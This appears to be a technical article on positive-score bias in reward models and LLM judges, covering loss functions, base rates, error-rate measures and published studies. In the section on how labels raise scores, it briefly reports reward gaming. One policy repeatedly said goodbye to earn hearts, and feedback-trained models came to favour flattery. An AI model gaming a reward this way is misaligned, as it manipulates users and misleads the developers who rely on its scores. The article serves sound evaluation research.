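# Positive-score bias in reward models and LLM judges, and methods for correcting it

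## What positive-score bias is and how it is measured

Developers of large language models cannot read everything their systems write, so they use other models to grade much of it. A reward model is a network trained on human or automatic labels to give an answer a numerical score for quality. An LLM judge is a language model, usually prompted to grade answers, that gives a verdict or a score. Positive-score bias, where "positive" means "judged good", is the tendency of either kind of model to give higher scores, or accept more answers, than accurate human judgement would.

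Developers use these scores to train models, choose between answers and decide which system to release. Whether an inflated score does harm depends on the kind of scorer and how the score is used.

### The scorers

The most common reward models are pairwise: they learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better, and training adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to get the higher scores. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired contests, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes as

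$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ turns their difference into a probability. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, and training does not fix the overall level of the scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) shows that such a model can approximate the true reward only up to an additive constant, so a score of 3 does not by itself indicate how good an answer is.

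A pointwise reward model learns from answers that carry their own labels. In the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the two standard losses. For good/bad labels it is the cross-entropy,

$$-\left[\,l \log p + (1-l)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $l$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, and $p$ is the model's output. For ratings it is the squared difference between the model's score and the rating. The level now carries meaning. If the model gives an average of 0.9 to a set in which 60% of the answers are good, it is 0.3 too high.

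*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on Meta's production chat models, uses "pointwise" in a second sense, for a model that scores each answer alone but learns from pairs. That model's loss contains only score differences, so the overall level of its scores is arbitrary, as in any other Bradley–Terry model.

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In the common scheme Lambert describes, each step is labeled correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far. To get one number for the solution, a user combines the step scores, for instance by taking their mean or minimum. Some labels record whether a step is correct in itself, and others record how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer. A mistake that the solution later repairs can look bad on the first kind of label and fine on the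 second.

An LLM judge can work without special training. The prompt contains the question, one or two answers, and instructions on what to look for. The judge typically writes a short assessment and ends with a verdict, such as a label like "valid", a rating, or a choice between the two answers.

### What the scores are for

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Filtering does the same on a larger scale, and the developer then trains a model on the answers kept. The selection rule affects which answers those are. In Lambert's example, with five prompts and four answers to each, taking the best answer per prompt keeps one from every prompt, while taking the five best overall keeps two from one prompt and none from another.

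In reinforcement learning the model in training, called the policy, writes answers, the scorer rates them, and an update makes well-rated answers more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the Chinese company DeepSeek, samples a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt and gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's score, $\bar{r}$ the mean of the group's scores and $s$ their standard deviation. The advantage is the answer's score minus the group's average, in units of the group's spread. Above zero, the answer becomes more likely; below zero, less likely. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.07, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training pushes the last answer down, however respectable a score of 0.7 may look by itself.

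Developers also want to stop the policy from drifting too far in pursuit of reward. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

In words: earn as much reward as possible on prompt $x$, minus a charge for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. The constant $\beta$ sets the price. The objective has an exact solution,

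$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by its total over all answers makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. With $\beta = 0.5$, an answer that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4.

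The last use is reporting, where a developer runs a judge over a system's answers and publishes the share it accepts, or compares that share with another system's. Reinforcement learning and best-of-N use scores to rank answers, but in a published pass rate the level of the scores is itself the result.

### Offsets and lost separation

The phrase "positive bias" covers three faults that behave differently.

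A uniform offset adds the same amount to every answer's score, which shifts the average but leaves the ranking unchanged. It can be measured by subtracting trusted reference scores from the scorer's own and taking the mean, which *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) calls leniency. *RewardVerse* (2026), a paper on scoring generated video, reports that a scorer using a fixed rubric was 0.771 points too high on average on a scale of 1 to 5, with a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.90. Inflation is not universal. Among six existing video reward models in the same paper, two put many scores near the top of the scale and two put many near the bottom, although the comparison first maps the models' different native scales onto 1 to 5, which could itself shift the averages. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a uniform offset is not an error because the overall score level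 is arbitrary, but it matters once someone sets a threshold.

An offset can also vary with the prompt or with some feature of the answer. The video scorer's ratings were too high on 15 of its 16 dimensions of quality, but 0.23 points too low on rhythm. Features such as length cause more trouble because they differ between answers to the same prompt, so a long, weak answer can outrank a short, good one. Pairwise models have this fault too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a skew towards longer answers of 60.1% in reward models and 33.7% in human preferences, and a skew towards jargon of 47.5% and 20.9% respectively. Since people also lean towards length and jargon, the bias is the excess over the human figure.

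The third fault is lost separation. Separation is how much higher a scorer rates good answers than bad ones. When it shrinks, bad answers get high scores because the scorer cannot distinguish them from good ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a version it calls false-positive overcrediting, in which plausible but incorrect reasoning steps get high rewards.

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychophysics, puts offset and separation on separate scales. Let $H$ be the share of good answers that a judge accepts and $F$ the share of bad ones. With $z$ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives

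$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left(z(H)+z(F)\right)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. The criterion $c$ measures the judge's threshold for accepting an answer, and a negative value means the judge is lenient. Both measures assume that the judge's evidence for good answers and for bad answers follows normal distributions with equal variance.

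In language models, the criterion and the sensitivity are mostly separable. In experiments in *Represented but misread* (2026), changing the order of the answer options moved the criterion by 0.78 on average and the sensitivity by only 0.16. Adding a sentence that stated the base rate, the share of cases of one kind in the data, moved the criterion by 0.42 and the sensitivity by 0.13. The small changes in sensitivity had no consistent direction. Leniency therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a figure measured under one prompt may not hold under another.

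### Why accuracy hides the bias

Suppose a judge accepts 94% of a system's answers. That is no evidence of bias. If 94% of the answers are good, a perfect judge accepts 94% of them. To find a bias one needs a set of answers with trusted labels, and then the error rates on good and bad answers separately:

- **True positive rate (TPR):** the share of good answers that the scorer accepts.
- **True negative rate (TNR):** the share of bad answers that it rejects.
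- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of bad answers that it accepts, which is 1 − TNR.
- **J:** TPR − FPR, also called Youden's J.

J is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose verdicts do not depend on quality. Safety teams often call a rule violation the "positive" case, which swaps TPR and TNR but does not change J.

In this example, two judges grade the same 1,000 answers, of which 925 are good. The first has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, close to the rates that *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured for language models that checked feedback on students' code. The second is a rule that accepts every answer without reading it.

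| | Judge | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers accepted, of 925 | 888 | 925 |
| Bad answers accepted, of 75 | about 56 | 75 |
| All answers accepted | about 944 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 90.7% | 92.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 60.5% | 50% |
| J | 0.21 | 0 |

The judge is less accurate than a rule that accepts every answer. The judge catches about 19 bad answers but rejects 37 good ones, and accuracy counts each mistake the same. Because the set has so few bad answers, a scorer can miss most of them and lose little accuracy. The rule also has a higher F1 score than the judge (96.1% against 95.0%), because F1 doesn't count correct rejections.

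Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and TNR, so the 75 bad answers together count as much as the 925 good ones. It equals (J + 1)/2 and therefore ranks judges in the same order as J. The judge scores a little above the empty rule on both measures, with a balanced accuracy of 60.5% compared with 50%, and a J of 0.21 compared with 0. A perfect judge would have a J of 1.

The acceptance rate hides the problem too. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write the rate that a judge reports when the true share of good answers is $x$ as

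$$y = \text{TPR}\cdot x + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-x)$$

In the example, $y$ is 94.4% and the true rate is 92.5%, so the judge inflates the rate by less than two points. On a set where half the answers are good, the same judge would give a rate of 85.5%, which is 35.5 points too high. A judge can also be biased when its average is correct. At a base rate of about 94.9%, this judge's two kinds of error cancel and the reported rate is exactly right, but it still accepts three in four bad answers.

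The same formula implies that the measured difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by J. If one system produces ten points more good answers than another, this judge shows a gap of 2.1. Under simple assumptions, the same factor scales the learning signal in reinforcement learning. Because J shrinks measured differences, Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy. They tested this advice in 100,000 simulated scenarios, each with three judges and five systems to rank. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the best judge for ranking 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew TPR and FPR uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of its judges were worse than chance, and the margins for real judges may differ. The argument also assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every system, which is false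 when a judge favours answers from its own model family.

J also combines a judge's leniency with its ability to separate good answers from bad ones. The judge in the example has a $d'$ of about 1.08 and a criterion of about −1.21, which is very lenient. The equal-width model predicts that moving its threshold to the midpoint between good and bad answers would give a TPR and a TNR of about 70% each. J would rise to 0.41 with no gain in separation, while accuracy on these 1,000 answers would fall to about 70%. A low true negative rate alone therefore does not show whether a judge's threshold is misplaced or the judge cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

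All of these rates also depend on the criterion used to label responses as good. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that accepting a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a true positive if the aim is correct answers and a false positive if the aim is valid reasoning. The same verdicts can therefore look accurate against one set of labels and lenient against the other.

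## How mostly positive labels raise a reward model's scores

A pointwise reward model learns both what distinguishes good answers from bad ones and how common good answers were in its training data. When an answer gives little evidence of its quality, its score depends mainly on how common good answers were. Mostly positive labels therefore raise scores. This can be sound inference or a bias, depending on where the labels came from and which answers the model scores later.

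### Where the skew comes from

PRM800K, which OpenAI released in 2023, is a common training set for process reward models. Human annotators labeled the individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a single wrong step makes a whole solution wrong. If each step independently had a 73.1% chance of being correct, a six-step solution would be entirely correct about 15% of the time. Real errors are not independent, but a solution that goes wrong at step eight still contributes seven correct steps, so a set of mostly failed solutions can supply mostly positive labels. The paper's second reason for the mostly positive labels is that correct answers are easier to collect from open sources, but this explains little about PRM800K, where about six in seven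 solutions are wrong.

When the labels come from users, the base rate also depends on who reacts and when. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Meta trained models to predict signals such as a thumbs-up. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied a lot between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role play and image generation, though the paper gives no figures. A model can reduce its training loss by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the answer. Suppose users gave nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down in one kind of conversation and equal numbers in another. A model that recognised only the kind of conversation would score every answer 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

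Meta found other distortions in the same data. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the models rewarded flattery. Users also tended to skip over clarifying questions and react to the concrete answer that followed, so the models scored long answers above clarifying questions. Meta decided to use these models only to help rank candidate answers for training data, and not directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

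Most users give no feedback, and their silence is hard to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats a signal such as copying an answer as the product of two events, the user liking the answer and the user acting on it. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a good reply in casual conversation. Suppose 60% of answers are good in both settings, and users copy 50% of the good factual answers but only 2% of the good conversational ones. If a developer counts silence as dissatisfaction, 30% of the factual answers and 1.2% of the conversational ones are labeled positive, although their quality is equal.

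User feedback can also be mostly negative. *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive, so dropping the neutral messages would leave almost entirely negative labels. The researchers then counted engaged follow-up questions as positive and searched the neutral messages for more positive cases. Their counts imply that positives made up roughly 30% of the 186,000 labels in the finished dataset. The share of positive labels therefore depends on the labeling rules as well as the quality of the answers.

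Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a "love reaction" model to predict whether a user would attach a heart to a message from Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so the team deliberately raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples and labeled the rest as negatives. Because 90% of the labels were still negative, an answer with no distinguishing features gets a low score from this model, whereas it would get a high score from a model trained on PRM800K.

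### What cross-entropy training learns

The effect of the base rate follows from the loss. Let $e$ stand for everything the model can read from a step, and let $q$ be the share of steps with that evidence whose label is "good". If the model outputs $p$ for such steps, its average cross-entropy loss on them is

$$-\left[\,q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p$ to zero gives $p = q$. So with enough data and a flexible enough network, the score is the probability that a step with this evidence has a positive label.

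Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts. Write $\pi$ for the base rate, the share of good steps in the training data. The odds that a step is good are the odds before seeing the evidence, multiplied by how much more often the evidence occurs in good steps than in bad ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;=\; \log\frac{P(e\mid \text{good})}{P(e\mid \text{bad})} \;+\; \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

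The left side is the log-odds of the score. The first term on the right, the log likelihood ratio, measures the evidence from this step. The second term depends only on the training data and is the same for every step.

For PRM800K, the second term is $\log(0.731/0.269) = 1.00$ if neutral labels count as incorrect. A step with no evidence either way has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so it scores 0.73. If the evidence is 2 to 1 against a step, the log-odds are $1.00 - 0.69 = 0.31$, which gives a score of 0.58 and still passes a threshold of 0.5. A step fails only if the evidence against it is stronger than 2.7 to 1.

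The table shows the score that the same evidence produces under three base rates: the 10% rate in the love-reaction training set, an even split, and the rate in PRM800K.

| Evidence about the step or answer | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% | Base rate 73.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 in favour | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| None either way | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 2 to 1 against | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
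| 4 to 1 against | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 to 1 against | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

A model that minimizes cross-entropy reproduces the base rate of positive labels exactly. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* describes the loss as amplifying the imbalance in the labels, which is a stronger claim than the derivation supports. Any amplification has to come from somewhere else, such as imperfect training or the way a user turns scores into verdicts.

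### When the base rate becomes a bias

If the model later scores steps from the same mix as its training data, 0.58 is the correct score for the step in the example, because 58% of steps with similar evidence are good. The average score is also correct, but a threshold can still accept too many steps. For example, a model that can't distinguish good steps from bad ones at all would score every step 0.731. The average would be exactly correct, but every step would pass a threshold of 0.5, so 100% of steps would be accepted when only 73.1% are good.

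The scores are wrong when the base rate of good steps in the policy's answers differs from that in the training data. Suppose only 40% of a new policy's steps are good, but good and bad steps each look as they did in the training data. The step with 2-to-1 evidence against it should now score 0.25, but the model still gives it 0.58. Every step's log-odds are too high by 1.41, and someone who knew both base rates could calculate and subtract this amount.

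Meta's love-reaction model has a mismatch of this kind by design. Raising the share of positives from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 111 and adds 4.71 to the log-odds. The model's average score for answers from Meta's baseline system was 0.0221, about 22 times the rate at which users left hearts, although the two figures come from different prompts. The model still ranked messages well, as expected under a uniform offset. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten versions of Meta's assistant, the average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the live reaction rate.

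The love-reaction data also contained an offset tied to a feature of the answer, and this kind of offset does change the ranking. Users tend to leave a heart as a conversation ends, so messages containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. Han and colleagues trained two policies, one with a small weight on this reward and one with a larger weight. Live love reactions rose by 9.7% and 28%, respectively, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8%. The policy with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even though the user had given no sign of ending the conversation.

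A reward model also scores steps close to the base rate when it can't tell whether they are correct. On an unfamiliar problem, it may not distinguish a subtle error from a sound step, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for both and both score about 0.73. Subtracting a constant would lower both scores by the same amount, so it wouldn't help separate the error from the sound step.

Results on harder problems fit this account only in part. The ProcessBench benchmark requires a scorer to find the first wrong step of a solution, or report that there is none. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used process reward model. The model found the first error in 72.0% of the flawed solutions to grade-school problems and 55.2% of those to the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. It also correctly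 reported no error in fewer of the flawless solutions to the Omni-MATH problems, 83.0% compared with 96.4% for the grade-school problems. A model that just fell back on a high base rate would have reported no error in more of them. Hard problems may have longer solutions, with more steps that the model could wrongly flag.

Wrong labels also inflate scores, even when the base rate is correct. Human step labels are expensive, so many developers label steps automatically. A language model continues the solution several times from each step, and the step counts as correct if any continuation reaches the right final answer. A faulty step can therefore get a positive label because the model fixes the mistake later. If each of eight continuations has a 20% chance of recovering from the error, the faulty step gets a positive label 83% of the time.

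Xie and colleagues labeled steps from 128,000 solutions in this way, then made a second set of labels in which another language model discarded any success that depended on correcting the step being labeled. Training on the second set raised the share of first errors found in grade-school problems from 33.2% to 55.6%, and the share of flawless solutions cleared from 92.7% to 94.5%. Both figures also improved on all three harder problem sets. Discarding these successes can only turn positive labels into negative ones, so it also lowers the overall share of positive labels. But that change alone would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other. Since both kinds fell, the cleaner labels must have made the model better at telling correct steps from incorrect ones.

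A small number of wrong labels can strongly affect a reward model if they all concern the same thing. Users in WildChat often complained when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, so those refusals were labelled as bad. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of these labels, about 0.3% of their dataset. On sensitive prompts, their 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal in 90.4% of test comparisons with the correction and 28.5% without it. On harmless prompts, it preferred the helpful answer in 72.0% of comparisons with the correction and 97.0% without it. The wrong labels had shifted the model's scores in favour of complying, whether the request was sensitive or harmless.

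### Why pairwise training has no base rate

Every pair in Bradley–Terry training contains one preferred answer and one rejected answer. Two excellent answers get the same kind of label as two hopeless ones, so the labels don't show how many answers are good. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a base-rate term added to every score would cancel. This is one reason PRISM, the training method proposed in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, compares pairs of steps.

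The drawback of training on pairs is that the zero point of the scores is arbitrary. When both answers in every pair respond to the same prompt, the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the loss. This caused a problem when Meta looked for difficult prompts by selecting those with low average scores. Its preference model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Comparing answers to different prompts would give those prompts a common zero point, and Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt.

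Pointwise training can rank answers almost as well as training on pairs. Han and colleagues took a public dataset of answer pairs, kept one answer at random from each pair, and labeled it 1 if the annotator had preferred it and 0 if not. A classifier trained on these single answers was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap narrowed as the data grew. However, random selection makes about half of the labels positive, so the experiment does not test the effect of skewed labels.

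Nothing in the pairwise loss holds the average score in place during training either. For a preferred answer with score $r_w$ and a rejected one with score $r_l$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -\left(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = +\left(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\right)$$

The loss pushes the two scores in opposite directions with equal strength. But the same network weights produce both scores, so an update meant to widen the gap can also move both in the same direction, and the loss will not correct that shift.

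Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report such a drift in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*. They trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores jumped at the ends of training epochs, around steps 5,000 and 10,000. The training loss fell as well, but the average gap between preferred and rejected answers hardly changed. They call this reward inflation. The rising average score could be mistaken for progress, but accuracy on held-out data stopped improving after the first epoch and then fell slightly. They also warn that different reward models use different score ranges, so comparing their absolute scores is meaningless.

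In pairwise data, wrong labels shrink the gap between the scores of good and bad answers. They don't raise scores overall, because pairwise training doesn't set an overall score level. The same researchers trained ten reward models on the dataset. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average gave the higher score to the answer that the annotator had rejected. Many of those labels are probably mistakes. For the 500 validation pairs on which the models disagreed most strongly with the annotators, GPT-4 agreed with the annotators only 16.4% of the time.

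### What process reward models accept

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* compares five scorers on PRMBench, a 2025 benchmark of reasoning steps. Qwen-PRM-7B (called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in the ProcessBench results) and ReasonEval-7B output a number for each step. ThinkPRM-7B and GenPRM-7B write their verdicts as text, and GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. The first two columns come from the paper, and the others are calculated from them. $d'$ and the criterion $c$ rely on the usual assumption of normal distributions with equal variance.

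| Scorer | True positive rate | True negative rate | J | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 0.26 | 1.18 | −1.09 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 0.17 | 0.90 | −1.25 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 0.34 | 0.99 | −0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 0.41 | 1.16 | −0.37 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 0.26 | 0.70 | +0.29 |

Four of the five scorers are lenient. Qwen-PRM-7B, for example, accepts more than two-thirds of the bad steps. GenPRM-7B is strict, rejecting most bad steps but also nearly half of the good ones. The two have the same J for different reasons. Qwen-PRM-7B separates good steps from bad about as well as GPT-4o does, and its low true negative rate comes mostly from a lenient threshold. GenPRM-7B has a stricter threshold but is worse at separating good steps from bad.

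About 86% of the steps in PRMBench are good, judging by Qwen-PRM-7B's error rates and the paper's report that 89.4% of the steps the model accepts are good. At that base rate, Qwen-PRM-7B is right about 86% of the time, no better than accepting every step, and GPT-4o is right about 79% of the time despite its higher J. A threshold chosen purely for accuracy on PRMBench would be even more lenient. The same leniency would cause far more errors on a policy that gets half of its steps wrong.

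The paper presents these rates as evidence that imbalanced labels and cross-entropy training make process reward models lenient. The derivation makes that plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it, because nobody varied the share of positive labels while holding everything else fixed. The five scorers differ in training data and output format, and GPT-4o differs from the others in almost every other way too. GPT-4o also tends to be lenient even though it is not a dedicated process reward model, so leniency must have other causes as well.

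The choice of test also affects how lenient a model appears. PRMBench penalizes faults such as redundancy as well as invalid reasoning, and Qwen-PRM-7B scored lowest on simplicity, the category that covers redundancy, with 52.1 compared with 71.0 for soundness. Some of its apparent leniency may therefore come from differing definitions of a bad step. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first real error, the same model outperformed GPT-4o on all four problem sets, both at finding errors and at recognizing solutions that had none. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training the same model on the same kind of data and changing only the balance of positive and negative labels.

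## Why LLM judges accept too many bad answers

A prompted judge such as GPT-4o has usually seen no labels for the task it grades, so a mostly positive training set can't explain its leniency the way it can explain a reward model's. Researchers have proposed other causes: training that makes models agreeable, errors that look plausible, judges that can't solve the task themselves, and the prompt. The evidence is strongest for plausible errors and the prompt.

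### How many bad answers judges accept

To measure the error rates of 14 language models, Jain and colleagues had each one write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students and then judge the feedback from all 14. Human experts labeled the comments from six of the models. The experts were lenient and counted a comment as valid even if it only explained the code. The invalid comments either made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that the student had not written.

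Experts labeled 5,973 comments and found 453 invalid, including 91 that referred to code that did not exist. Most of the LLM judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge that rejected only the 91 comments about nonexistent code would reject 20% of the invalid comments, close to the rate of a typical judge in the study.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest true negative rate, 53.5%, and the lowest true positive rate, 83.8%. These rates give a $d'$ of 1.07 and a criterion of −0.45. The judge in the earlier worked example, whose rates are typical of this study, had almost the same $d'$ but a criterion of −1.21. If the usual assumption of normal distributions holds, Gemini 2.5 Pro separated good comments from bad no better than a typical judge, and it caught more bad comments because its threshold was stricter.

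All 14 judges also accepted the same 26% of the invalid comments. If each judge had independently missed 75% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have accepted only about 2% of them. Either these comments contained errors that are hard for language models to detect, or the experts applied a standard that the prompt did not convey. Shared misses also limit how much voting can help. A majority vote of the 14 judges had a true negative rate of only 19.2%, so the paper also tests vetoes and a regression correction.

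The judges usually overestimated the share of valid comments, but not always. Human experts found 92.8% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments valid, while the judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The lowest estimate was 17.6 points too low, the largest error any judge made on the six labeled models.

### What a judge does when it is unsure

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, describe leniency with two numbers. A judge gives the correct verdict with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it ignores the answer's quality and says "correct" with probability $P_+$. The acceptance rates for good and bad answers are then

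$$\text{TPR} = P_c + (1-P_c)\,P_+, \qquad \text{FPR} = (1-P_c)\,P_+$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $J = P_c$. The model therefore separates how far a judge's verdicts depend on quality ($P_c$) from which way the judge leans the rest of the time ($P_+$, where 0.5 would mean no lean).

The researchers fitted the model to verdicts on answers to 400 trivia questions. This was an easy setting, because the judges saw reference answers and human annotators agreed with their own majority vote about 98.5% of the time. The last two columns below follow from the fitted values.

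| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | over 99% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | 0.87 | 96% | 26% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 96% | 9% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 74% | 6% |

All of the eight judges with published estimates leaned towards "correct" except JudgeLM, a model fine-tuned for judging. Llama-3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo had the same $P_c$, but Llama-3 leaned further towards acceptance. Applying the model to the student-feedback task gives a $P_c$ of 0.21 and a $P_+$ of 0.95 for a typical judge, and 0.37 and 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strictest judge in that study. By this estimate, even Gemini accepted about three-quarters of the comments it couldn't assess.

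A lenient judge can still make more false rejections than false acceptances. At the rates in the table, GPT-4 Turbo does so whenever more than about 69% of the answers are good, because there are then so many more good answers to reject than bad ones to accept. Thakur and colleagues found that their best judges made more false rejections, which is compatible with a $P_+$ above 0.5.

The model restates the true and false positive rates in different terms, so it can't explain why a judge leans towards acceptance. This lean is sometimes reasonable, because when most answers are good, accepting is the best guess for a judge with no other evidence.

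### Verdicts and conversations in the prompt

Users often include a few graded examples in a judge's prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested whether the verdicts in those examples change the judge's leniency. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, compared a video model's answers with reference answers from two video question-answering benchmarks, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. The researchers varied how many of the four examples in the judge's prompt had a "yes" verdict and kept the answers to be judged the same.

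Two people labeled 200 answers from each benchmark, and another language model settled their disagreements. This consensus accepted 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers. The last two columns of the table come from the published error counts.

| Benchmark | Example verdicts | Judge's acceptance rate | Good answers accepted | Bad answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 73% | 62% |
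| NExT-QA | 2 yes, 2 no | 55.5% | 63% | 54% |
| NExT-QA | 2 yes, 2 no | 55.0% | 68% | 62% |
| NExT-QA | 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 94% | 24% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 yes, 3 no | 64.0% | 76% | 58% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 yes, 2 no | 61.5% | 69% | 52% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 yes, 2 no | 66.0% | 79% | 56% |
| MSVD-QA | 3 yes, 1 no | 83.0% | 90% | 29% |

Three "yes" examples raised the judge's acceptance rate to 29.5 points above the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points above it on MSVD-QA. Three "no" examples left it within two points of the consensus on both. With mostly positive examples, the judge's error rates look much like those on the student-feedback task. These examples mainly changed the judge's threshold for accepting an answer. Its $d'$, which measures how well it distinguishes good answers from bad ones, was 0.84 on NExT-QA and 0.71 on MSVD-QA, within the range of 0.43 to 0.95 for the other example sets.

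Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards answering "yes", so positive examples would add to the bias, while negative examples would first have to overcome it. Their data support this only weakly, because the judge accepted about as many answers as the humans did when its examples were balanced. They also did not record the probabilities the judge gave to "yes" and "no", which would test the idea directly.

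The evidence for the asymmetry comes from one small judge and two sets of examples, one skewed positive and one skewed negative. The positive set also had a different mix of question types, which may explain some of the asymmetry. A comparison using a single example per prompt partly addresses this concern. Acceptance rates were 5 to 7 points higher with a "yes" example than with a "no" example, and one of the "yes" examples came from a set with the standard mix. However, the video model also saw the example in that comparison, so the example may have changed the model's answers as well as the judge's verdicts.

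This judge was still unreliable with balanced examples. Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.17 and 0.36 for the judge and the human consensus, compared with about 0.69 for the two human annotators. On NExT-QA, the judge with balanced examples wrongly accepted 33 to 40 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 36 to 42. Because these errors nearly cancelled out, its acceptance rate was close to that of the human consensus, even though it was wrong about more than a third of the answers.

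Jain and colleagues gave their judges one worked example, in which the comment is judged "valid". This may have contributed to the low true negative rates, but the team didn't vary the example, so the size of any effect is unknown. People who write prompts often choose good answers as examples, which would also push judges toward accepting answers.

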